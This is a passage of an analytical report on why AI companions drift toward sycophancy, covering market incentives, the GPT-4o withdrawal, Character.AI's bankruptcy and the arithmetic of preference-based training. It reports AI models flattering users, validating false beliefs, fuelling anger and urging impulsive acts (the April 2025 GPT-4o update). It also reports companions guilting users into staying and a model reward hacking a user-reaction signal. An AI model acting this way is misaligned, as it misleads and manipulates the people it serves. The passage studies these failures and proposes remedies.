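In Gentzkow and Shapiro's model, concern for a reputation for accuracy restrains news outlets from slanting their reports only when customers might find out the truth. They point out that weather forecasts show relatively little bias, and that local sports columnists do not unduly favour the home team when predicting results. Competition can also help, because a rival's report may expose a distortion. Before the 2000 US presidential election, television news treated the two candidates more evenly in places with more competition.

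Companion users seldom get such feedback. A man who stops speaking to his brother on a companion's advice will never know what would have happened if they had stayed in touch. A rival companion can't expose the mistake, because it would have only his account of the quarrel.

Some users check one chatbot against another. Mullainathan and Shleifer describe a "conscientious reader" who reads two newspapers with opposite slants and so finds the facts each leaves out. Comparing works less well with companions that adapt to their user, because both are likely to slant towards her views. She then learns only what she would have learned from the less slanted one alone.

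A companion that adapts to each user has an audience of one, so it most closely resembles Mullainathan and Shleifer's newspaper whose readers all share a belief. Gentzkow and Shapiro's theory suggests that people who want sound advice might also reward agreement, because they take it as a sign of good judgement. If so, showing users how earlier advice turned out might change what they choose, but it would make little difference if they simply enjoy agreement.

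### Whether models are becoming more agreeable

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) ran the most direct test of these market pressures in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*. They gave 1,510 Americans ten decisions each, such as how much money to send to a stranger or how to invest. Before most of the decisions, participants said which way they were leaning and talked to an AI for about three minutes. One version of the AI imitated an ordinary consumer chatbot, and the other had an extra instruction to help people feel confident in the way they were leaning.

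Participants slightly preferred the ordinary version. On five-point scales, they rated the more sycophantic one 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again, though this was only marginally significant. Participants knew that this choice would take effect for a few of them, so it was more than a stated intention.

To see how sycophantic companies' models are, Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same 60 opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies. Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. But sycophancy rose only slightly across models released since 2024, and the trend was not statistically significant. Even if it continued, models would take about ten years to become as sycophantic as the more sycophantic version in the experiment.

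These results are evidence against a race towards ever more flattery, but not against the market selecting for agreeable models. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that companies may already have found the level of agreement that users like best. If so, competition would have made models agreeable up to that level and no further, which is consistent with Naveed and Fain's finding that extra sycophancy did not increase user satisfaction. The experiment did not include a version that was less agreeable than usual, so it cannot show whether companies have made their models too agreeable.

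Decisions about money also differ greatly from confiding in a companion. Participants were keenest to consult the AI when a decision was complex or had a correct answer, and less keen when it was a moral one. The ordinary version of the AI favoured people's initial leanings, but it still brought the choices of people who leaned in opposite directions 0.22 standard deviations closer together, apparently because it also gave them useful information. Conlon and Schwardmann acknowledge that sycophancy may have stronger effects when someone's identity or ego is at stake.

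### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

In August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. GPT-4o had a reputation for pleasing people, and OpenAI had withdrawn an especially flattering update to it that April. Within hours of the removal, thousands of users protested online, many with the hashtag #Keep4o. OpenAI brought the model back within days, but only for paying subscribers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026).

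Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 English-language posts on X that used the hashtag. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described depending on it for work or other practical tasks. Some people found GPT-5 less creative or disliked its manner, and one wrote, "I don't care if your new model is smarter."

Others objected mainly because OpenAI had decided for them. "I want to be able to pick who I talk to," one user wrote. Lai concludes that the loss of choice helped turn private grievances into a collective protest about users' rights. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) classified about 57,000 posts from the movement and found that the complaints went well beyond the model's personality. About 10% of the posts concerned users' rights and the governance of AI.

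The protest shows that a vocal group can change a company's decision without leaving, which the simple selection argument doesn't account for. It doesn't show how many people wanted GPT-4o, because Lai's sample of posts came from only 381 accounts. It also doesn't show that they wanted sycophancy, because GPT-4o and GPT-5 differed in many ways, and people can miss a model's humour or warmth without missing its agreement.

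OpenAI (2026) announced in January that it would, after all, retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, and said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Fortune* that users protested again, partly because they found the newer model cold.

The 0.1% figure probably understates demand. OpenAI did not say whether it was a percentage of all users or only of those who could select GPT-4o. If it covered all users and, say, one in twenty paid, 2% of paying users would have chosen the model on a given day. Users also had to choose it over a newer default. Even so, the figure suggests most people did not care enough about GPT-4o to keep using it.

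OpenAI tried to satisfy users who missed GPT-4o by adding settings to its newer models. It said that their feedback had shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and that users could now choose a base style such as "Friendly" and adjust the model's warmth and enthusiasm. A warmer style need not be more agreeable, so these settings might give people the manner they missed without the flattery. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* adds that developers could still use GPT-4o in their own products. Demand that is too rare for a general assistant to serve by default can still support a smaller companion app.

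So far, these events are more consistent with a market in which people with different tastes choose different models than with one in which the most agreeable model displaces the others. The company with the most to gain from pleasing users retired its best-known agreeable model, but kept some of what users liked about it as an option.

### Companions that hold on to users

Agreement is only one way to keep users. Chen and Hiniker use the term "relationship-based deceptive patterns" for designs that exploit people's wish to look after a relationship, such as a companion that claims to need its user's care. They also describe Nika AI, an app whose companions write a journal entry about their feelings once a conversation passes fifty exchanges. A user who feels that someone is waiting for her may return even if she is tired of praise.

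Companies that select for retention may therefore end up with companions that are clingy or manipulative but not especially validating. In the earlier example, guilt could produce the two-point advantage as easily as agreement could. A company that looked only at the percentages could not tell which had caused it, and might copy the wrong feature.

Retention figures can also hide users' dissatisfaction. Noshin and colleagues found that some people who thought ChatGPT was manipulating them with flattery began to use it only for practical tasks, so they would still count as active users. Many participants believed OpenAI had deliberately made ChatGPT sycophantic to keep them engaged, while others blamed the training process or users' own preferences.

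Neither users' suspicions nor a companion's behaviour is evidence of a company's intentions. Knox and colleagues list commercial incentives, training for engagement, and training data that contain the same behaviour among the possible causes of harmful traits. A model that has learned from romantic fiction may beg someone to stay because characters in that fiction do. If the begging works, the company still benefits, so it has little reason to look for the cause.

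### The collapse of Character.AI

The last step of the selection argument assumes that keeping users is profitable. Character.AI had millions of users, many of whom talked to their characters at length, but it filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) summarises the company's finances as reported in Koebler's *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (2026), which drew on a declaration by the chief executive. In 2025, the company spent $10 million a month on computing. Its total revenue never exceeded $5.3 million a month. By August 2026 it was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, even after cutting staff and switching to cheaper models.

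PYMNTS's *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026) points out that a companion's running costs rise with every conversation. Under a fixed monthly subscription, someone who talks for three hours a day pays the same as someone who talks for ten minutes but costs the company far more, so the company would like people to keep paying but talk less. Advertising changes this because longer conversations leave room for more advertisements. Character.AI introduced advertisements in mid-2025 and in-app purchases in early 2026, so it had more to gain from long conversations by the time it went bankrupt.

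Lawsuits added to the company's troubles. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Dupré, 2026) reports that earlier in 2026 it settled several cases brought by families who accused the platform of pushing teenagers towards self-harm and suicide. *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (CBS News, 2026) quotes the chief executive as blaming "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds". The published figures do not separate legal costs from other costs, but the computing bill alone was almost twice the company's best monthly revenue, so it would probably have been in difficulty even without the lawsuits.

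Nothing in these accounts suggests that users left because the characters agreed with them too much or too little. Koebler argues that larger AI companies face similar costs but can raise more money or, like Google and Meta, draw on advertising revenue. If he is right, the companions with the richest owners may be the ones that survive, regardless of what users prefer.

*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) names a newly formed company, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, as the winning bidder for the platform, at just over $32 million. Investors had valued the business at $1 billion in 2023. The announcement says the platform will keep operating under its new owner, so users may notice little change. The sale was contentious because of what users had confided. Dupré reports that 42 state attorneys general tried to block it and counted more than 21 million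 American accounts in the data, 2.1 million belonging to minors.

### Pressure from businesses, courts and governments

Business customers give developers a reason to limit sycophancy. A firm that uses AI to check contracts loses money if the AI approves a bad one, and the firm eventually finds out. Companion users lack this feedback, which Gentzkow and Shapiro consider so important. But most companion use takes place in general assistants, so people who confide in ChatGPT may benefit from what accountants and programmers demand of it.

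That protection is limited. A model that is accurate about contracts may not be frank about a user's marriage, and a developer can sell a strict version to businesses and a more indulgent one to everyone else. A specialised companion app may have no business customers.

Legal liability mainly deters severe harm. A family can sue over a death and point to particular messages. Someone would find it much harder to prove that months of agreement had made him less satisfied with his friends, especially since the average effect in the three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues was small. Liability therefore gives companies a strong reason to handle talk of suicide carefully, but only a weak one to disagree with users about their quarrels.

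Governments have also concentrated on the most visible dangers. California's Senate Bill 243, which took effect in January 2026, requires companion chatbots to make clear that they are not human if a user might reasonably think otherwise. Operators must have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts and, at least every three hours, must remind users they know to be minors to take a break. Anyone harmed by a violation can sue. Since November 2025, New York has required similar safeguards for users at risk of suicide and regular reminders that the companion is not a person. Neither law limits how much a companion may agree with its user.

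Some rules deal more directly with how companies keep users. The European Union's AI Act bans manipulative techniques that distort people's behaviour and are likely to cause significant harm. Draft rules that China's internet regulator published in December 2025 went further. Under the draft, providers could not make emotional dependence or the replacement of social contact a design goal. They also had to remind users to pause after two hours of continuous use and let them leave without obstruction.

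Regulators have some experience with such tactics from online dating. Chen and Hiniker describe a US Federal Trade Commission order against Match Group, which had used misleading notifications of romantic interest to sell subscriptions. The order restricts deceptive advertising and requires the company to make cancelling simpler. A regulator could apply the same approach to companion apps that send messages begging users not to leave, because the messages are evidence. Agreement is harder to regulate, since the same sentence can be sycophantic for one user and true for another.

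## How preference-based training turns approval into behaviour

Competition affects which companions survive, but preference-based training builds people's preferences directly into a companion. Even if raters only slightly prefer agreement, training can produce a companion that agrees nearly all the time.

### How a slight preference becomes a habit

The reward model usually turns raters' comparisons into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. It gives every reply a reward, *r*, and assumes that the chance of reply A beating reply B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

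chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*r*A − *r*B)))

When two replies have the same reward, raters pick each one half the time. If they pick an agreeable reply over a frank one 55% of the time, the agreeable reply's reward is higher by the natural logarithm of 0.55/0.45, or about 0.20.

The developer next trains the companion to earn as much reward as possible, minus a penalty for drifting away from the original model. The number β (beta) sets the size of the penalty. If training fully succeeds, each reply's share of the companion's output follows this rule, where ∝ means "in proportion to":

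new share ∝ original share × exp(*r* / β)

A small β means a weak penalty and therefore strong optimisation. The table shows how often the companion gives the agreeable reply after training if raters prefer that reply 55% of the time.

| Share before training | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12% | 45% | 86% |
| 50% | 55% | 88% | 98% |
| 90% | 92% | 98.5% | 99.8% |

If the companion starts out giving the agreeable and frank replies equally often, training with a β of 1 makes it reproduce the raters' own split. With a β of 0.1, the reward gap counts ten times as much, and the companion gives the agreeable reply 88% of the time, even though the raters were close to indifferent. The reward model predicted their preference correctly, but training pushes the companion towards the highest-scoring reply, even when its lead is small.

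These figures apply to ideal training run to its end point, and developers normally stop earlier. A reply's reward also reflects its accuracy, clarity and length, so a frank reply may gain more reward for being accurate than it loses for being unwelcome.

### The conditions for amplification

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this kind of training makes a model more sycophantic. RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the best-known form of preference-based training. They consider messages in which the user expresses a false belief, and divide the model's possible replies into those that endorse the belief and those that correct it. In the notation used here (their β is the inverse of this one), the share of endorsing replies changes by:

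*p*(1 − *p*)(*E* − *C*) / *Z*

Here *p* is the share of endorsing replies before training, *E* is the average of exp(*r*/β) among endorsing replies, *C* is the same average among correcting replies, and *Z* is the average among all replies. In the example where *p* is 50% and β is 0.1, *E* is 7.44, *C* is 1 and *Z* is 4.22. The share therefore rises by 0.25 × 6.44 / 4.22, or 38 percentage points, from 50% to 88%.

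Sycophancy rises only if *E* is greater than *C*. Even then, it rises little if the model initially endorsed the belief almost always or almost never, because *p*(1 − *p*) is close to zero.

The strength of the optimisation can determine whether training makes endorsing replies more or less common. Suppose a model starts by endorsing and correcting users equally often. Every correcting reply has a reward of 0.2. Nine in ten endorsing replies have a reward of 0, and the tenth, which is unusually charming, has a reward of 0.6. With a β of 1, training lowers the share of endorsing replies to 47%. With a β of 0.1, which means stronger optimisation, the charming replies become much more common and the share rises to 85%. A developer who compared only the average rewards, 0.2 for corrections and 0.06 for endorsements, would have expected the share to fall.

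A reward model can learn to favour agreement from comparisons between a reply that endorses what the user says and one that corrects it. Shapira and colleagues show that, if the Bradley-Terry model fits the raters' choices, the average reward depends on the raters' average log-odds of choosing the endorsing reply. Endorsing replies can therefore win most comparisons and still receive a lower average reward than corrections. For example, if they win nine comparisons with 55% of the votes each and lose the tenth with only 5%, the wins add 1.8 to the total log-odds and the loss subtracts 2.9, which makes the total negative.

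To find out how common the tilt is, Shapira and colleagues added a user's mistaken belief to factual questions and instructed a model to write 64 replies endorsing the belief and 64 correcting it for each question. Publicly available reward models gave the endorsing replies a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. The researchers then had a model write several replies to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of candidates grew, the chosen replies became more sycophantic on questions with the tilt and less so on the others. Optimising against these reward models would therefore make a model more sycophantic on a large minority of questions, even though they scored corrections higher on most.

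### Whether raters prefer agreement

The best-known evidence that raters reward agreement comes from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023). The researchers took 15,000 pairs of replies from a dataset in which crowdworkers had picked the more helpful reply in each pair. They used GPT-4 to compare each pair on 23 features, then estimated how much each feature mattered with the others held constant. Matching the user's beliefs was among the best predictors of which reply the crowdworkers chose. But no single feature changed a reply's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points, and the crowdworkers also favoured truthful replies. A 55% preference for agreement, as in the worked example, is about as large as these data support.

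Sharma and colleagues also tested replies to 266 misconceptions, using the reward model used to train Claude 2. The model scored a persuasive sycophantic reply above a bare correction 95% of the time. The sycophantic reply usually lost to a correction that explained the error, but it still won 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions. Crowdworkers also tended to prefer the explained correction, though less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. The test measures persuasion more than the wish to hear agreement, because the crowdworkers were judging replies to someone else and each sycophantic reply was the best of 4,096 attempts.

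Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) ran a newer test at Meta, described in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. Their AI grader rated each reply on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation, and judged whether the user's claim was valid. The table shows how often people preferred the more or the less agreeable reply.

| Dataset | Who judged | More agreeable | Equal | Less agreeable | Margin |
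|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, which Sharma and colleagues also used | Crowdworkers in the role of the user | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public website for comparing models | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

Excluding ties, the more agreeable reply won 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% in Community Alignment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe this preference as weak. But a 59% win rate corresponds to a reward gap of 0.36, which is larger than the gap in the worked example, and strong optimisation could turn it into a habit of agreeing. Some of the more agreeable replies may have won because they were better in other ways.

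Much of the agreement was also deserved. When users made valid factual claims, the margin was about +14 points in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and training a reward model to favour agreement with true statements doesn't teach sycophancy. But the results for invalid claims about morals or personal conflicts matter for companions. The margin for these claims was +23.4 in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment, where annotators slightly preferred replies that pushed back.

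Community Alignment also provides a little evidence about users' views of themselves. When users made unsupported claims about themselves, annotators favoured the less agreeable reply by 7.7 points. That figure doesn't distinguish users who overrate themselves from those who underrate themselves, so it cannot show whether annotators were rejecting flattery or agreement with harsh self-criticism.

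### AI judges and user profiles

Some developers replace human raters with an AI judge that scores replies against written criteria. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested whether well-meant criteria could encourage sycophancy. They deliberately chose 20 values that seemed likely to do so, including supportiveness, empathy and social harmony, and had Claude Opus write the criteria without mentioning sycophancy. The supportiveness criteria rewarded replies that "validate their views", and the social harmony criteria favoured avoiding contentious corrections "even when the user is factually wrong".

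For each value, the researchers trained one copy of a small Llama model with a judge that favoured the value and another with a judge that favoured its opposite. After 1,000 steps, the models agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of cases when the judge favoured the value and 36.9% when it favoured the opposite, a gap of 2.95 points. For supportiveness alone, the gap was 5.98 points. A model trained with a neutral judge agreed inappropriately in 37.9% of cases, so emphasising the values added only about two points. However, the gap nearly doubled between steps 500 and 1,000, so longer training might have widened it. Some randomly chosen values also increased inappropriate agreement, while others reduced it. Kind-sounding criteria can therefore teach a model to agree too much, but the experiment doesn't show how often they do.

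Giving models a description of the user had an even larger effect and required no further training. Across 14 models, inappropriate agreement rose by 6.97 points when a one-paragraph description of the user came directly before the user's message. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A description of somebody else made little difference. When a long conversation separated the description from the message, agreement was still 2.4 to 3.5 points higher than with no background.

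The users in this test were synthetic, and real companions may store messier information. But if remembering users makes a companion more inclined to agree with them, one of the features people value most could increase sycophancy. Some of Chen and Hiniker's participants gradually stopped using a companion after it lost its memory of them.

### Which stage of training is responsible

Developers usually begin preference-based training only after they have trained a base model to predict large amounts of text and fine-tuned it on example conversations. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) measured sycophancy after each of these stages in three openly documented models, using three benchmarks. After fine-tuning on example conversations, the models already had at least 92% of their sycophancy score after preference-based training. The preference stage raised the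 score in only four of the nine model-benchmark pairs, by 4.2 points on average.

The benchmark closest to companion use covers personal advice and disputes. The base models scored between 41% and 53% on it. After fine-tuning they scored roughly 75% to 84%, and the preference stage then changed the scores by no more than four points.

These results are strong evidence that raters' preferences are not the main cause of sycophancy in these three models. They are consistent with Shapira and colleagues' formula, which allows little amplification in a model that already agrees most of the time. The preference stage could also have removed the sycophancy, but it mostly left it in place. Sharma and colleagues made the same point about Claude 2, which was already sycophantic when its reinforcement learning began.

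Preferences may also have entered earlier, through the example conversations. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that larger commercial models wrote many of these, and that those models had gone through preference-based training. A small developer could copy a flattering style this way without collecting any comparisons. The three models have only 3 to 8 billion parameters, so larger models may behave differently.

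Researchers disagree about where sycophancy comes from partly because they measure different behaviours. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 versions of open models on multiple-choice questions. The base models were already swayed by a suggested answer, more so when it came from a professor than from an unreliable person. But they largely kept their answers when a user objected, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." Every later version abandoned correct answers more often than its base model did. Deference to other people's claims thus seems to come from the text used to train the base model, while giving in to an objection develops as the model is trained to be an assistant. That later training includes both example conversations and comparisons between responses, so this contrast alone does not show that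 raters caused the change.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The withdrawn update to GPT-4o is the clearest public case of users' approval contributing to sycophancy in a product. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on several reward signals, each with a different weight. For this update, it added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

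Suppose, using invented numbers, that the main signal gives an agreeable reply 0.3 less reward than a frank one, and the thumbs signal gives it 0.5 more. If the main signal has 80% of the weight, the agreeable reply's combined reward is 0.14 lower than the frank one's. If that weight falls to 60%, it is 0.02 higher. If both replies start out equally likely and β is 0.1, the agreeable reply's share after training would be 20% in the first case and 55% in the second, even though only the weights differ.

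OpenAI's pre-release tests did not catch the problem. The small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users' response. It completed the release on Friday 25 April. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

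On Sunday night, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company acknowledged that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. It gives no result for a version without the thumbs signal, so we can't tell how much that signal contributed. It does show that the company trained the model partly on users' approval and then relied on users' approval to decide whether to release it. If users like replies that are too agreeable, that test will favour the same fault as the training.

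### Training for warmth

A developer can also make a model more sycophantic without asking anyone to compare replies. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations in a warmer style while preserving their content. They trained five models to imitate the warmer replies, then tested the models on general knowledge, medical questions, common falsehoods and conspiracy theories.

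The warm models' error rates were on average 7.4 percentage points higher than the originals'. The gap was 11 points when users stated a false belief, 11.9 when they said they were sad, and 5.2 when they expressed admiration for the model. All but the smallest warm model did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so a developer who relied on those tests would probably have missed the change.

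To check whether any retraining would have done the same damage, the researchers also trained three of the models on replies rewritten in a cold, concise style. Error rates stayed about the same or fell. The warm replies were shorter than the originals, but this explained little of the difference.

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher suggest that people often soften the truth when they want to be kind, so a model that learns warmth from human language may also learn to avoid contradicting people. Their definition of warmth included validating language, so they changed more than tone. Asking a model to be warm had weaker and less consistent effects than retraining it, and they do not claim that every way of making a model warmer has this effect. They also tested the models on questions with correct answers, unlike the question of whether someone is a good sister.

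Still, the result matters for companions because training one to be warm may also make it somewhat more likely to agree with users. It would be worth checking whether the "Friendly" style that OpenAI introduced after users complained about GPT-5 has this effect on ChatGPT.

### When the user is also the judge

Companion companies can collect judgements from their own users as well as from paid annotators. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta used both to train the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The main reward came from annotators' judgements of which reply was more engaging. The team considered signals from users too noisy for that role, but used them to select training examples, with other models predicting whether a user would continue the conversation within ten minutes or give a thumbs-up.

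In week-long tests with real users, seven of eight new versions increased engagement, with gains of up to 19.4% on a measure of engagement depth. A company can therefore use this method to make a companion hold people's attention better. The characters did not necessarily become more agreeable, though, because the annotators also marked down needless refusals and repetitive phrases.

*Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) reports that Han and colleagues (2025) went further, training a reward model on users' reactions alone to predict positive reactions in a live product. They reported a gain in live use, but also pressure towards reward hacking, in which a model earns high scores in ways its developers did not intend.

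Unlike a paid rater, a companion's user wrote the message being answered and may believe it. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that people who judge replies to their own messages reward agreement more than outsiders do, because they hold the mistaken belief that the reply should correct. The results from Meta are compatible with this. Users of Chatbot Arena, who chose replies for themselves, rewarded agreement with invalid moral claims far more than the recruited annotators of Community Alignment did. The two datasets also differ in their topics and instructions, so this is only weak evidence.

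On the other hand, only the user can know whether the reply made her feel understood. Paid raters are not a neutral standard either. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that stressful working conditions could shift many raters' judgements in the same direction, so that collecting more comparisons would not remove the bias. They propose ways to test this but have not yet shown that it happens.

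The kind of signal a company collects may also determine whether its companion learns to praise people or to confirm what they believe about themselves. In the studies that Kwang and Swann reviewed, people's ratings favoured praise, while their choices favoured confirmation. If the same is true of companion users, thumbs-up buttons will encourage praise, while side-by-side choices will give more weight to confirming what users believe about themselves, including a low opinion of themselves. Users who rate a compliment straight after reading it may also not have had time to find it unconvincing. No experiment has yet trained companions on each kind of signal and compared them.

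Whether a user returns is a cruder signal of what she liked, but even a small effect on returning could change a companion's behaviour. Suppose a company uses the probability of returning as the reward, and agreeable replies raise it by two percentage points. If half the companion's replies were agreeable before training and β is 0.01, ideal training would raise that share to 88%. A 55% preference for agreeable replies would produce the same share with a β of 0.1.

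Users also want different things from a companion, and the companion usually can't tell which user wants what. In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested what a model learns in this situation. They trained it on the emotional reactions of simulated users, some of whom privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. They then gave it 500 posts by people Reddit readers had judged to be at fault in a dispute, and 500 by people the readers had cleared.

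The original model endorsed 34% of the people at fault. Training raised that rate by three to four percentage points for every ten percentage points of validation-seekers among the training users, and did not raise it when there were none. The trained model was as good as the original at distinguishing posts by people at fault from posts by people who were not, but it endorsed both more readily.

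Asking for honesty barely helped. When people told the model to say directly if they were in the wrong, its endorsement of people at fault still rose by 11 points, compared with 13 points when they made no request. In effect, users who wanted a frank answer got a more flattering one because other users had rewarded flattery. Zhang and colleagues used simulated people and mainly one small model. Five of six usable models that other teams had trained for empathy showed a similar pattern when compared with their original versions, but they also differed from those versions in many other ways.

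When the model could see each user's goal during training, it learned to endorse users seeking validation at least 96% of the time, whether or not they were at fault, and became more critical of at-fault users with other goals. Most users never state such a goal, but a companion with a long memory could infer it from the replies they have liked. The users who most want agreement would then receive the most of it, and a test that averaged results across all users might show little change.

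## What to train companions on instead

A user's rating straight after a reply shows whether she liked it, but not whether it was true or helped her. Developers could ask other people to judge replies, ask users again later, measure how users are doing, or score how comforting a reply is separately from how much it agrees with the user. They could also leave the training alone and change how the companion behaves while people are using it.

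### Choosing the raters and the comparisons

The simplest change is to keep collecting comparisons but choose the raters and conversations more carefully. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest recruiting a more representative range of raters and checking, before training, how those raters treat valid and invalid claims. A developer could then adjust the weight of each kind of conversation so that a preference for agreement does not dominate in conversations where users need correcting.

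Suppose raters pick the agreeable reply 70% of the time when the user is right and 40% of the time when the user is wrong, and the reward model cannot distinguish the two cases. If users are right in 80% of the comparisons, the agreeable reply wins 64% of the time overall and receives 0.58 more reward. Weighting the two cases equally reduces that lead to 0.20. The lead disappears only when the cases where users are wrong have two-thirds of the weight, but then the companion also gets no extra reward for agreeing with users who are right. Reweighting therefore works best if the reward model can also detect when users are wrong.

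Giving some comparisons extra weight can also backfire if raters like unwarranted agreement. Users of Chatbot Arena clearly preferred agreement with invalid moral claims, so giving those comparisons extra weight would make a companion more sycophantic. Their overall preference for agreement was 7.8 points when little was at stake and 16.3 when a lot was. In Community Alignment, it stayed below two points. Bhattacharjee and colleagues think Chatbot Arena's users may have picked the replies they personally liked, while Community Alignment's annotators had broader values in mind. If that is right, different instructions might produce less sycophantic comparisons, but the datasets differ in too many other ways to be sure. Giving the same raters both sets of instructions would show whether the instructions make a difference.

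### Scoring comfort and agreement separately

When raters choose the better reply, their answer mixes how well the companion understood the user with whether it took her side. A developer could instead ask the woman with the price list how well each reply understood her, and have a separate grader check whether it endorsed anything that the evidence did not support:

reward = understanding − *λ* × unwarranted endorsement

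Here *λ* (lambda) sets the size of the penalty, and unwarranted endorsement is 1 if the reply contains any and 0 otherwise. Suppose her work appraisals are excellent, and she rates the confirming reply 8 out of 10 for understanding and the acknowledging reply 7. With any *λ* above 1, the acknowledging reply scores higher after the penalty, so the companion learns to sympathise about her afternoon without agreeing that she is bad at her job.

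Automated graders can make this kind of judgement fairly well. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' grader agreed with the majority of human labellers on 92% of 299 examples. Unlike many others, their scheme also counts a strong challenge to a valid claim as a fault. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) points out that common measures of sycophancy treat zero as the best score, so they cannot show when a model has overcorrected.

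However, a grader's only information about a user's life is what the user has said. It can check a claim about vaccines but not a user's claim that her manager despises her. Prolonged training also tends to teach a companion to exploit the grader's mistakes, so a small error rate could have a large effect.

The penalty also has to be narrow. In *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026) score replies for three forms of social sycophancy: emotional validation, vagueness and acceptance of the user's premises. A developer who minimised the total score would discourage sympathetic replies such as "What a horrible afternoon" along with unwarranted endorsements.

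### Waiting for the consequences

People could also rate advice after they have acted on it. A man who asks whether to confront his brother could report a month later how it went, and the developer would use his report as the reward. Advice that felt good but led to trouble would then receive a lower reward.

The best evidence for waiting before collecting ratings comes from Overall and colleagues' study of couples, in which same-day ratings undervalued direct requests for change. Waiting would also let users rate the consequences of following a companion's advice. *Ask Don't Tell* (Dubois, Ududec and colleagues, 2026) cites research by members of the same team which found that people readily follow personal advice from AI, but that it does not improve their well-being.

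Late ratings are noisy because much of what happens after a piece of advice has nothing to do with it. If frank advice turned out well 55% of the time and agreeable advice 50%, a developer would need nearly 1,600 ratings of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A large company could easily collect that many, but it is harder to deal with missing ratings from people who have stopped using the app. If half of all advice turned out badly, and users whose advice turned out badly were half as likely as the others to still be using the app, two-thirds of the ratings would be favourable.

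A shorter delay would avoid some of these problems. A developer could ask users for their ratings the next morning, when a compliment may seem less convincing than it did at night. But in Swann's experiments, people with negative self-views were more likely to choose the critic once they had time to think. If companion users do the same, next-day ratings might reduce flattery but train the companion to confirm people's low opinions of themselves.

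Developers could instead train companions on measures of users' loneliness, mood or time spent with friends, rather than on users' opinions of the replies. *Confiding in AI* (2026), a Princeton undergraduate thesis, gives some support for this. It analyses 36,027 conversational turns from 52 Replika users over 21 days and finds no correlation between how much people liked the chatbot and their well-being. People who liked it more also expressed more distress, negative self-talk and repetitive negative thinking in their messages. A companion trained to be liked might learn to prolong such conversations, though people in distress may just be more grateful for company. With 52 people, a correlation would have to reach about .27 to be statistically significant, so a modest link between liking and well-being remains possible.

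Well-being is too coarse a measure for scoring individual replies. If a user gets 20 replies a day from her companion and fills in a questionnaire once a week, each score reflects 140 replies as well as her job, health and family. Well-being is more useful for comparing finished versions of a companion. About 390 people per version would be enough to detect a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, the size of the effect on social satisfaction in the three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues. Detecting a difference of 0.1 would take about 1,570 per version.

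Such a trial would have let OpenAI check its April 2025 update without relying on users' approval. It would also have delayed the release by weeks, and it could still miss harm that its questions didn't cover. For example, a companion might raise its users' mood by talking them out of difficult but necessary conversations.

### Instructions and steering

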